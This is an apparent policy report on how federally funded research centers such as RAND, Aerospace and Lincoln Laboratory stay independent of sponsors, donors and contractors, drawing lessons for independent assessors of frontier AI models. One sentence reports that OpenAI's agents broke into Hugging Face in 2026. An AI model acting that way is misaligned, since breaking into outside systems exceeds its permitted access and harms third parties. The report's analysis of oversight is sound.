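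The reviewers were also surprisingly blunt about their own administration. They said the military's own laboratories had lost about 14% of their workforce because of hiring freezes and resignation offers, and called much of the loss "indiscriminate". So officials can sometimes criticize their superiors in public. But the review was mostly about how quickly laboratories turn research into equipment, and a center could do well by that standard without ever giving its sponsor bad news.

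### When the sponsor has a stake in the answer

The Defense Department buys frontier models, so it may have a stake in what an assessor finds. In March 2026, during its legal fight with Anthropic, it ordered its offices to remove the company's products from their systems within 180 days. The department was then also deploying models from OpenAI and Google. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the change would cause little disruption, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief*.

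Michael's office also oversees the department's whole FFRDC program. It is the primary sponsor of Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, three of the four centers that Liu proposed as outside assessors of frontier models.

If Lincoln Laboratory found that an Anthropic model was safer than its competitors, Anthropic's lawyers could cite the result against the department that funds the laboratory. If it instead found a serious flaw in a model the department had just deployed, the finding would embarrass the officials who chose that model. The laboratory's managers would understand this without Michael having to say anything.

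A center could reduce the problem by setting its tests and pass marks before it knows which model it will receive, then giving every developer's model the same tests. Staff could score the answers without knowing which company's model produced them, though some would probably guess from the style. These measures would not help if the sponsor chose not to order a test of a model it liked. Using Homeland Security's center would remove the Pentagon's direct interest, but the secretaries of both departments answer to the same president.

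### What the government's audits measure

GAO has reviewed the oversight of these centers several times in recent years and found that sponsors know little about what happens to the advice they buy.

In 2019 GAO found that sponsors judged the value of studies mainly by surveying the offices that had requested them. The Air Force, for example, asked those offices to rate each RAND project from 1 to 10. Neither the Defense Department nor the centers' primary sponsors tracked whether anyone carried out the studies' recommendations, though RAND's Project Air Force had begun its own tracking in 2015. When the Air Force reviewed that center that year, it described 28 of 207 completed projects as examples of useful work, all chosen by RAND.

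Some defense officials reasonably objected that counting recommendations would miss much of a study's value, because a good study may only set out the options. A center that knew its sponsor was counting could also improve its score by recommending what the sponsor already planned to do.

The centers check much more carefully for financial conflicts. IDA asks whether staff or members of their households have ties to companies in the field, and may waive a conflict over a holding in a single company only if the holding is worth less than $15,000. One RAND employee who inherited stock during a project sold it. These rules are sensible, but they do not address an analyst's fear that the sponsor will cancel the next project. Some defense officials told GAO that a sponsor's control over a center's business affairs helps prevent conflicts of interest. It does help prevent commercial conflicts,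 but it also makes the center more dependent on its sponsor.

By 2022, the sponsors of six of the ten defense centers had told GAO they struggled to measure effectiveness. Michael's office, then under a different official, had no guaranteed access to the sponsors' yearly performance assessments, and sponsors had resisted its requests for spending figures on individual projects. GAO recommended that the department require sponsors to share the assessments, and the department agreed. As of GAO's June 2025 update, the recommendation was still open and a revised policy was under review.

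The Department of Homeland Security has similar gaps. For the department's major reviews, each center supplies summaries of 12 to 14 tasks that demonstrate its skills. GAO interviewed 17 program managers who had overseen the centers' work, and only one had discussed with the department's oversight office how his agency used the results. According to GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024), response rates to the department's user surveys ranged from 43% to 100%. GAO made eight recommendations and still listed all of them as open in 2026.

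A low response rate can make a center look much better than it is. Suppose 43% of users reply and 90% of them are satisfied, but only half of those who did not reply are satisfied. The true figure would be:

(43% × 90%) + (57% × 50%) = about 67%

The main problem with satisfaction ratings is that they measure independence poorly, even if every office responds. An office that receives a correct but unwelcome finding has good reason to call the work unhelpful, so a center's ratings could fall when it does its job well. Strategic Air Command, for example, would probably have given the bomber basing study a low score in 1953.

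### Which safeguards hold up

Having several sponsors is probably the most effective protection against sudden retaliation. JASON found another sponsor within weeks, while the Army's Operations Research Office, which had only one important client, lost its director. But a secretary can take away the budgets of two sponsors in the same department with one decision. A center that assesses AI models should have sponsors in at least two departments, each with its own contract, so that neither can cut off the other's work as the Pentagon nearly did with JASON.

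Money for self-chosen research deals with the questions that sponsors never ask. Congress already lets the nuclear weapons laboratories set aside a few percent of their budgets for projects their own directors pick. A similar fund for RAND's three defense centers, which spent $157 million in fiscal year 2024, might receive 5%:

$157 million × 5% = about $7.9 million

In the 2010s the Pentagon's five study centers received roughly $400 million a year from the department for about 600 projects, or around $670,000 each. At that price the fund would pay for about 12 studies a year:

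$7.9 million ÷ $670,000 = about 12

Rising costs since then would reduce the number, but even five or six would be enough to examine a few neglected dangers. The sponsor could still block a study by withholding data, so the fund would work best for questions that analysts can answer with public models and unclassified tests.

A right to publish is valuable only if the sponsor cannot delay publication indefinitely. The sponsoring agreement could give officials 60 days to identify classified or proprietary material and then let the center publish everything else. For a secret study, the center could at least publish the title, the date and the name of the office that received it, so that Congress or an inspector general would know what to ask for.

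Publication can also protect disagreement within a center. In October 1969 six RAND analysts, including Kellen and Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, published a letter calling for American forces to leave Vietnam within a year. Other RAND analysts publicly disagreed. Readers could see that RAND's experts were divided. Four years earlier, officials who heard only Gouré's briefings might not have known about such divisions.

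Reporting to Congress gives a center or a testing office a second audience, but the weapons-testing case shows that this offers limited protection. The law required the office to publish an annual report and barred weapons from full production without its approval. That made the office hard to abolish, but Hegseth could still remove most of its staff. In 2025 the office shortened its list of weapons to oversee, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asked Congress to consider whether to explicitly require that some classified and fast-track programs stay under review. A law on AI assessments should therefore specify which models the assessor must examine and fund the work, as well as requiring a report.

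GAO also noted that the testing office relied on a collection of digital test data that IDA managed, and suggested that the department might need its own. An agency that hires a center to test AI models should keep a complete copy of the results, or it could lose years of comparisons when the contract ends.

Congress is not a neutral protector either, as the surrender vote showed. A center that sends its reports to committees should send them to both parties on the day the sponsor gets them, so that no one can release selected parts first.

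Outside review is the most common safeguard on paper, but it often tests whether a center could be replaced, which wouldn't reveal whether the center had softened a finding. Lincoln Laboratory's sponsor asked a panel of independent experts whether any other organization could do the same work. The Navy hired a company to look for alternatives to the Center for Naval Analyses. The company narrowed 1,645 possibilities to 21, and the Navy concluded that none of those had all the necessary skills.

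Gallo notes that the Defense Business Board has recommended that independent experts also judge the quality of each center's work every seven to ten years. That interval might suit a center that studies aircraft maintenance, but several generations of AI models would be released between reviews. A center that assesses AI needs a smaller review every year, by people its sponsor does not choose. A body such as the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine could appoint them.

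These reviewers should pick completed studies at random, as GAO suggested Homeland Security could do, rather than let the center choose them. They should compare drafts with final versions, interview the analysts without their managers present, and see every proposal that the sponsor rejected or postponed. One rejection may only mean that money was short. But if a sponsor had rejected three proposals in a row to test whether operators can shut off an AI system it was buying, the reviewers could ask why and report the answer.

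## Staying independent of AI developers and private donors

A research center can be independent of its sponsoring agency and still depend on the companies whose products it assesses, or on donors invested in those companies. The Air Force had a similar problem in the 1950s, when the company directing its missile engineering was funded by a company that sold missile parts.

### The company that directed the missile program

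In February 1954 an Air Force committee reported that the United States could have an intercontinental missile by 1960. According to a declassified account released by the National Reconnaissance Office, neither the Air Force nor industry had enough skilled people to manage such a project. So the Air Force hired the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, a new engineering company, to work out how the engines, guidance and other parts had to fit together and to check the manufacturers' work. Its engineers saw both the Air Force's plans and the manufacturers' confidential data.

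That knowledge would have given Ramo-Wooldridge a large advantage if it had started competing with the manufacturers, so its contract barred it from making hardware. But its backer, Thompson Products, supplied parts for aircraft and missiles, and the Office of Technology Assessment notes that the ban did not cover Thompson. The two companies merged in 1958 to form TRW, which put the missile work in a subsidiary called Space Technology Laboratories (STL). If STL had chosen a TRW valve because it was better than a competitor's, the competitor would still have had reason to doubt the choice and to hold back data the next time STL asked for it.

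Rivals objected, and committees in both houses of Congress investigated between 1957 and 1959. The Air & Space Forces Association's *‘Nonprofits’—Who’s Got a Better Way?* (1961) quotes critics who saw Ramo-Wooldridge as "another private contractor pursuing its stockholders' interests first". The Atlas and Thor missiles had both flown successfully by the end of 1957. The House committee acknowledged the missile program's success but still concluded in 1959 that STL would have to become a nonprofit to keep working for the Air Force. Congress objected to STL's position without waiting for proof that STL had abused it.

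TRW would not give up STL, so the Air Force sponsored a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, which opened in June 1960. It had 15 employees after a month and more than 1,700 after six months. About three quarters of its staff came from STL, so the Air Force kept many of the same engineers while changing what their employer could gain from their advice.

### What Aerospace could and could not do

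Aerospace helped plan missiles and spacecraft, judged manufacturers' proposals and oversaw their technical work. It could not make products or pay dividends, and it could have lost its tax exemption by doing commercial work.

Aerospace also needed information from manufacturers that had contracts with the Air Force but not with Aerospace. Jensen's *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer* describes how "enabling clauses" in the manufacturers' own contracts solved this problem. The clauses required each manufacturer to attend meetings, answer requests for technical information and accept technical direction from Aerospace. If a direction changed the terms of a contract, the Air Force and Aerospace had to issue it together as a numbered directive, because only a government official could commit the government to pay for the change.

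Aerospace accepted trade secrets on the understanding that it would protect them like its own but hand them to the government if required. A manufacturer that found this inadequate could negotiate a special contract for particular data. Employees in sensitive jobs regularly disclosed their outside interests to top management. In 1961 the Air Force issued a policy for five of its nonprofits, including RAND and MITRE. It called for trustees to disclose private interests that conflicted with their duties and stay out of the affected matters.

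Jensen was Aerospace's general counsel, so he had an interest in reporting that industry and government liked these arrangements. But the arrangements lasted, and Aerospace is still one of the largest defense centers.

The enabling clauses worked because the Air Force was the manufacturers' customer and could make cooperation a condition of being paid. AI developers earn most of their money outside the federal government, so a federal agency has much less power to make them cooperate with an assessor. This makes the assessor more dependent on their goodwill.

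### How an assessor could become dependent

Developers control the models, much of the computing power and the jobs that many AI researchers want. Free access is the most immediate source of influence, because a developer can stop providing it. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. An assessor could replace the credits with its own money. At $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in the British cyber test, 300 runs would cost:

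300 × $168 = $50,400

A developer can refuse access to an unreleased model no matter how much funding an assessor has. An assessor who worries that a harsh report will lead the company to withhold its next model might soften or delay the report, even if no one at the company asks for that.

Grants can create a less direct dependence. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One of them, Redwood Research, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). This arrangement is better than having OpenAI pay for the whole investigation, but Coefficient Giving has AI investments. In October it promised future equity from them to a malaria charity (Against Malaria Foundation,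 *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).

The chief executive of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Much of the money for checking AI companies could therefore depend on those companies' share prices. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people about the chance that the leading developers would lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them guessed that it was above 10%. If a foundation had half of its assets in those companies, such a crash would cost it:

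50% × 80% = 40% of its assets

It might then cut grants just as struggling developers were looking for ways to save money on safety.

An analyst who owns shares in an AI developer could lose money if the developer's model does badly in a test, while shares in a rival create the opposite incentive. Donors can also push research toward alarm. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophes will tend to fund researchers who share that worry, and those researchers may look harder for danger than for evidence of safety.

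The hope of a future job is harder to detect because no money has changed hands. In January 2026 Tino Cuéllar, a Stanford law professor, became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to oversee the company on the public's behalf. He left the trust later that year to join the company, according to Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he did anything improper as a trustee. But outsiders cannot tell when an overseer starts considering a job at the company, and many analysts at research centers have a reason to consider one because AI developers pay more. That could make their work more lenient or more critical, because developers also hire people who are good at finding flaws.

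### The dispute over RAND in 2023

RAND had several of these ties. Its president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and security in the Biden White House. In September 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed him among the trust's first five trustees. The trustees could not profit from Anthropic's success, but they would eventually choose a majority of its board.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave RAND about $16 million for work on emerging technology, mainly the risks of AI. That was roughly 4% of RAND's recent yearly revenue from contracts and grants. The larger gift, in October, was $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) explains that he used it for a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a new center on China and a research fund. Open Philanthropy gave another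 $2.5 million the next year, again to spend at his discretion, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* (2024).

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies that trained the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts, especially for that section.

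Critics thought the combination was improper. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, argued in a letter to Matheny that the order would protect established AI companies from new competitors, and that RAND was close to some of those companies. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct RAND researcher, had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023, and Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, had been an early investor in Anthropic. The letter also claimed that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023.

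The House Science Committee was concerned about scientific quality and fair process. In December 2023 its Republican and Democratic leaders wrote to the director of NIST, which was setting up the testing center now called CAISI. They objected that NIST planned to fund outside research on AI safety without announcing how it would choose the recipients. They also complained that findings in AI safety research often relied on each other and had not faced enough criticism from experts. Press reports identified RAND as one of the groups NIST planned to work with.

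RAND played down its part in the order, with a spokesperson saying it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. White House officials decided what to put in the order, and RAND routinely gives officials advice they can use. RAND maintains that its research is "guided solely by evidence and data" regardless of who pays for it, and that it uses donations for work that is too new or urgent to attract ordinary clients. Advanced AI fit that description in early 2023, when few agencies were asking for such studies.

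Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* had noted that his term was already due to end on December 31. Nine months later, Cruz's letter still described him as a trustee and incorrectly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies".

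The match between RAND's recommendations and the order is good evidence of influence but not of bias, since officials could have adopted the ideas because they were sensible. There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy or Anthropic told RAND what to recommend. RAND's experiment on biological attacks, published in January 2024, found no significant effect from AI, a result that would not have helped someone trying to stir up alarm.

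But donors can influence research without changing its findings. RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine what it studies. Open Philanthropy's money helped RAND hire and train people to work on the dangers the foundation considered most important. A donor worried about monopoly might instead have paid for a study of how reporting rules affect small companies. Matheny had a more straightforward conflict. For about six weeks he helped oversee Anthropic while RAND, which he ran, was advising on rules that would apply to Anthropic and its competitors. He owned no shares, so he had no financial interest, but he still had responsibilities to both organizations.

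### RAND's federal centers and its donor-funded work

The federal rules on conflicts of interest apply to RAND's four FFRDCs, three for the Defense Department and one for the Department of Homeland Security, but not to the rest of RAND. They cover Project Air Force when the Air Force asks it to assess a model, but if a foundation pays another part of RAND to write about the same model, RAND's own policies and the terms of the gift apply instead.

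Donors have funded much of RAND's best-known AI work. VentureBeat reports that gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, paid for a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft and for the RAND center that one of the report's authors led. More recent publications from RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology state that they were funded by donations and RAND's own operating income, and that donors have no influence over the findings. RAND publishes a list of its funders, but its general description of its finances gives no total for AI. Federal agencies pay for most of RAND's work, so RAND as a whole would survive the loss of a few donors much more easily than its AI program would.

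The legal line between RAND's FFRDCs and its donor-funded work is clear, but outsiders often miss it. They share a president, a reputation and some staff. Cruz's letter criticized RAND's donor-funded work on AI alongside misinformation research that Homeland Security had bought. Matheny's trusteeship could have raised doubts about an FFRDC study of Anthropic even if every analyst had followed the rules.

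Defense centers do not rely on AI developers' money, as Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists argues. But a center's parent organization can have other divisions with other funders, so a sponsor needs to check the funding of both the center and its parent.

### Other ways to choose and pay evaluators

In 2026 the government and the developers were also using commercial evaluators, and there was a proposal for a new body to assign them.

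| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense research center | Federal agency | Federal agency | Depends on its sponsor |
| Scale AI with CAISSI | The two partners, by agreement | Each partner covers its own costs | Scale sells to AI developers |
| Auditor hired by a developer | Developer | Usually the developer | A harsh auditor may lose the client |
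| Proposed clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | AI companies, through fees | Companies can decline to join |

CAISSI has worked with Scale AI since February 2025 under a cooperative research agreement, which lets the government contribute staff and facilities but not money. Their first test, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model got about 67% right. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop.

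The government chose chemistry as the subject, and a Scale executive said that officials should interpret the results and make the policy decisions. The partners also kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. These protections are useful, but Scale sells training data to AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta, which makes its own models, paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. Scale's position resembles STL's because it helps set the test while one of its owners has products to be tested. A supplier can more comfortably publish a finding that is unflattering to developers in general, as DualChem's main finding is, than one that is unflattering to its best customer. CAISSI could ask Scale to keep the people who write the test away from those who sell training data, and have someone else score Meta's models.

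The companies' September agreement with the White House relies on auditors whom each developer hires. A developer knows its own systems and can give an auditor a lot of help quickly. The weakness is that developers can choose a lenient auditor. If one of five qualified auditors is lenient, every developer may pick that one, but if someone else assigns auditors at random, each developer has only a one in five chance of getting it.

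An experiment in India suggests that such independence matters. Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat normally picked and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year study of 473 plants, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

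The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit those who meet them and assign them to audits. AI companies that joined would pay fees to support the auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under government oversight partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president.

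The claim that safety assurances rest entirely on developers' own tests and on evaluators they select goes too far, since CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also test models. But both institutes depend on developers' cooperation. So would the clearinghouse if companies could choose whether to join, because a company that disliked its auditor could leave. There may also be too few qualified auditors at first for random assignment to make much difference, especially after excluding those with recent ties to the developer.

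Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* describes a less ambitious option, an independently run fund. It would pay only assessors that have a record of red-team testing and good internal security and that use approved methods. The fund could start without an act of Congress, but it could not make a company accept an assessor.

A clearinghouse would work well for audits of safety controls and for tests that do not need classified information. For the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409, a defense or homeland security center would still have an advantage, because few private auditors would have enough staff with security clearances.

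### Terms to put in the agreement

A sponsor could write stricter rules on developers and donors into its agreement with a center. The parent organization, its leaders and the analysts should all disclose gifts, free computing, shares, board seats and job negotiations. Aerospace's employees disclosed their interests to management, but a center assessing AI should also disclose them to its sponsor and outside reviewers. Each published assessment should list the important ties near the start. Under this rule, anyone reading a RAND study of AI regulation in autumn 2023 would have learned that RAND's president was an Anthropic trustee.

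An equity ban should apply to everyone who works on an assessment or can change it, and to their households. It should cover the developer, its main investors and its direct competitors. Ordinary index funds can be an exception. If an analyst has $200,000 in a fund with 5% of its money in the developer, and a bad report cuts the developer's share price by 10%, the analyst loses:

$200,000 × 5% × 10% = $1,000

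The ban should also cover funding. The sponsor should pay the full cost of an assessment, including computing, so that the center does not need credits from the developer or a grant from one of the developer's investors.

Cooling-off periods are harder to arrange. A sponsor might want analysts to wait a year before joining a company they have assessed, but California, where several leading developers are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. Congress could impose a waiting period, as it already does for some former federal officials. Without such a law, the center could require analysts to report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin and immediately stop any work involving that developer. It could also have a second analyst recheck their recent findings. A long waiting period would make it harder to recruit analysts, who already earn less than they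 could in industry, so it should apply only to those with substantial influence over an assessment.

The developer must sign for access to be guaranteed, because an agreement between a sponsor and a center cannot bind a third party. A modern enabling clause would go into the developer's testing agreement or its contract to sell models to the government. It should name the versions the center will receive, including one without safeguards, and the dates access starts and ends. The developer could pause the tests in a security emergency, but a government official would decide when they resumed. The center would keep its results and could report them without the developer's approval, after removing trade secrets and classified details.

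The clause should also cover the developer's next several models, because if access ended after one assessment, the center would still have a reason to please the developer. Commerce or the Defense Department could ask for these terms when it next buys a model, but a developer that did not want the sale could refuse them. Only a law could make every frontier model developer accept an assessor it had not chosen.

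## Getting findings acted on

A research center's finding can be sound and independent and still change nothing. Wohlstetter's team got its bomber study accepted by giving dozens of briefings. Other findings have influenced decisions because a report proposed a specific fix, analysts took government jobs, or engineers kept testing a weapon for years.

### A proposal to put locks on nuclear weapons

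Crews kept the nuclear material in early atomic bombs apart from the explosives until shortly before use. By 1957 the United States was switching to "sealed-pit" weapons, which came fully assembled. These were faster to use, but an accident or a rogue soldier could in principle set off a full nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command was also starting to keep armed bombers ready for takeoff.

The sociologist Fred Iklé wrote *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958) for RAND with a psychiatrist, Gerald Aronson, and a statistician, Albert Madansky. They considered faulty equipment, human error and deliberate misuse by someone with access to a weapon. Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons and more widely using sensors that keep a warhead from arming until they detect the conditions of a real flight.

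No weapon had exploded by accident, but that record was less comforting than it looked. Suppose crews had moved or loaded weapons 10,000 times without a nuclear explosion. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as:

3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

If crews then handled weapons 10,000 times a year, that rate would produce three explosions a year.

Others worried about this before RAND did. William Stevens was an engineer at Sandia, which designed the weapons' electrical systems. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, traces the work to early 1957 and to Donald Quarles, the Air Force secretary and a former Sandia president. His concern led to a board of military officers, which reviewed 14 sealed-pit projects in less than seven weeks and made 18 recommendations.

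In January 1958 an Air Force safety group noted that anyone who knew the circuits of a new missile warhead could set it off with a few pieces of equipment and a little time. The group proposed relying on guards. Robert Peurifoy, Stevens's supervisor, also wanted protection inside the warhead, and had Stevens add switches that would close only when they sensed the missile's motion. Sandia was working on sensors months before RAND recommended them. Iklé visited the laboratory during his study and looked at its devices, so he probably learned as much from the engineers as they did from him.

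RAND has a better claim to credit for the lock. Stevens describes Iklé's idea of a lock sealed inside the warhead as "perhaps the first conceptualization" of the coded locks that followed. Stevens spent three decades at Sandia and had no obvious reason to exaggerate RAND's contribution.

### From Sandia to Kennedy's order

The hardware was originally developed to protect nuclear demolition charges. A sensor that detected flight would not work on them, because soldiers would place them by hand. By 1960, Donald Wilkes of Sandia had invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. Two of his colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, showed it to Harold Agnew, a physicist at Los Alamos.

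That December, Agnew went to Europe as scientific adviser to members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. They inspected 15 nuclear weapon sites in eight countries. American law required the United States to keep custody of its weapons, but some were already on allied aircraft and missiles. Agnew later recalled seeing a lone young American with a rifle guarding aircraft that carried nuclear bombs. When he returned, he realized that Sandia's switch could give the United States the control that the committee thought was missing.

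In a secret study sent to the new Kennedy administration in early 1961, the committee called American custody of the weapons "fictional" and asked for new ways to arm and disarm them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and some Pentagon studies concluded that guards were enough. The services even disliked the lock's name, "prescribed action link", and had it changed to "permissive action link". Smith and Cotter kept demonstrating the lock in Washington, carrying about 25 pounds of equipment onto commercial flights from Albuquerque.

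Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. A memorandum titled *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) shows that he had decided to resume by May 1, 1962. One of his conditions was that the locks receive top priority.

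On May 29 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him five options:

| Weapons to receive locks | Total cost (millions) | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | $2.9 | June 1963 |
| All weapons for allied forces, except British systems in Britain | $8.1 | October 1963 |
| All weapons for allied forces | $10.2 | December 1963 |
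| The above, plus most weapons for American forces in NATO | $15.2 | March 1964 |
| The above, plus American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | $23.4 | August 1964 |

Wiesner also explained that the locks would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter troops from using a weapon without permission, but that an enemy who captured a weapon might eventually get around its lock. He answered the Joint Chiefs by pointing out that, in an emergency, commanders could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready as before.

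Eight days later, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy chose the last and most expensive option. He also ordered urgent research on better locks. The Air Force had its first installation kits about seven months after the money became available.

### How much credit RAND deserves

RAND deserves credit for proposing the lock early and for getting senior officials to treat deliberate misuse as a serious danger. Stevens also credits Iklé's work with helping establish the program that screens people who handle nuclear weapons. But Wilkes invented the switch for another purpose, Agnew saw how to use it, and the committee made it a political issue. Kennedy's order was mainly about control of weapons in Europe. It left out Strategic Air Command's bombers in the United States and the Navy's submarine missiles, although Iklé had also been concerned with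 bombers and accidents at home.

RAND's report might have had little effect if Sandia had not built a working switch before anyone in the military asked for one. Stevens thought this was Sandia's particular strength. Many think tanks produced concepts and many companies built hardware to order, but few organizations connected the two. Even so, Kennedy's order came three years and eight months after the report.

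Approval also didn't guarantee that anyone would install a fix. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One went through most of its normal arming steps as it fell. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Sandia's investigators concluded that a single switch, still in its safe position, had prevented a catastrophe. Sandia's response to the 1957 board had already led it to design a modification that would have made the bombs respond better to such an accident, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking that such modifications reached the weapons promptly.

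### The economists who took over the Pentagon's budget

Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven, both economists from RAND, could influence decisions much faster because they worked for the person making them, Robert McNamara. Hitch was McNamara's comptroller, and Enthoven ran systems analysis under Hitch and later became an assistant secretary.

Before McNamara, the defense secretary usually gave each service a share of the budget and let it choose most of its own weapons. Hitch grouped programs by purpose instead. He put Air Force bombers, Air Force missiles and Navy submarine missiles in one category, strategic weapons, so McNamara could see how much destructive power another billion dollars would buy from each. Enthoven's staff then wrote many of the papers in which McNamara explained his choices to the president.

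The Skybolt missile shows how this worked. The Air Force wanted B-52s to launch it from about 1,000 miles away, mainly to destroy Soviet air defenses before other bombers arrived. The analysts compared it with the Minuteman missile, which could reach the same defenses from an underground silo in about half an hour. A B-52 would need several hours to fly within range and might not survive a surprise attack on its base. Skybolt was also likely to be less accurate and reliable. Kennedy put its cost at $2.5 billion.

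In August 1962, Hitch and the Pentagon's research director, Harold Brown, advised McNamara to cancel Skybolt, and he did so that December. Air Force leaders thought this was a serious mistake. They argued that commanders could recall a bomber after takeoff but not a missile, and that the country shouldn't rely on missiles nobody had used in war. Skybolt had failed its first five flight tests, but other missiles had recovered from early failures. On December 22, after the cancellation, the Air Force reported that a sixth test had succeeded.

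Many officers also resented taking direction from civilians with little military experience. Enthoven, who was 30 when McNamara took office, reportedly told one general, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." He had a point, since experience of conventional bombing could not show how a nuclear war would go. But an analyst who had never commanded a bomber wing could easily miss practical problems that its officers knew well.

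The comparison with Minuteman was reasonable, but it left out Britain's dependence on Skybolt. Britain had canceled its own long-range missile and planned to buy Skybolt to keep its bombers useful. American officials knew this but handled Skybolt's cancellation so badly that it caused a crisis between the two governments. Kennedy settled it by agreeing to sell Britain Polaris submarine missiles.

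The decision came four months after the advice, compared with nearly four years for the locks. In return, Hitch and Enthoven gave up their independence. They had to defend McNamara's decisions and could no longer criticize them in public, as outside analysts might have. The services hired their own analysts to argue back, and Enthoven's old office lost much of its authority when a new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, arrived in 1969. The budgeting system lasted much longer because the department needed a budget every year and kept using the system to prepare it.

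### AI specialists between RAND and the White House

AI specialists have more often moved from government to RAND than the reverse. Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott both came from the Biden White House, and Alstott went on to run RAND's center on technology and security. They knew the process for writing an executive order and which officials to call.

The clearest result was the reporting requirement in President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which RAND's staff had helped to draft. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever their capabilities. The Commerce Department began collecting information and proposed a permanent rule in September 2024, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

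RAND's advice got into the order quickly because its staff and the officials understood each other. But the people at RAND had no continuing authority over the policy, and many of their contacts left with the administration. Hitch, by contrast, spent four years running the system he had proposed, long enough for others to depend on it.

### SAGE and the arrival of missiles

Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE gained influence by building what they had recommended. Their Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) was a network for finding Soviet bombers. Radars sent data over telephone lines to large computers, and Air Force operators used the results to direct fighters and missiles toward the bombers.

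The idea came from a committee led by the MIT physicist George Valley. The committee needed a computer fast enough to follow aircraft as they moved, but several manufacturers dismissed Valley as a crackpot. Wiesner, then at MIT, told him that the university already had such a computer, which its Navy sponsor was about to abandon. In September 1950 the team used it to track an aircraft.

MIT's president, James Killian, was reluctant to start another military laboratory and first asked for a study of whether the country needed one. Eleven of the study's 28 members had ties to MIT. The group endorsed both Valley's plan and the new laboratory, and most of its members then went to work there, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Three later directed the laboratory.

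Their advice may still have been good. In 1951 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and long-range aircraft but no long-range missiles, and existing radars could easily miss a low-flying bomber. But many of the study's members might benefit from a favorable answer, and the members had little idea how large the project would become. The Air Force's chief scientist had expected a laboratory of about 100 people costing $2 million a year. During the 1950s the laboratory employed about 1,800 people and cost more than $20 million a year.

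The whole network cost far more. IBM, which made the computers, gives a common estimate of about $8 billion, including 56 computers at $30 million each:

56 × $30 million = $1.68 billion

*The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015) puts the total at about $10 billion. Both figures are consistent with MITRE's *The SAGE Story*, which says the system cost more than the Manhattan Project.

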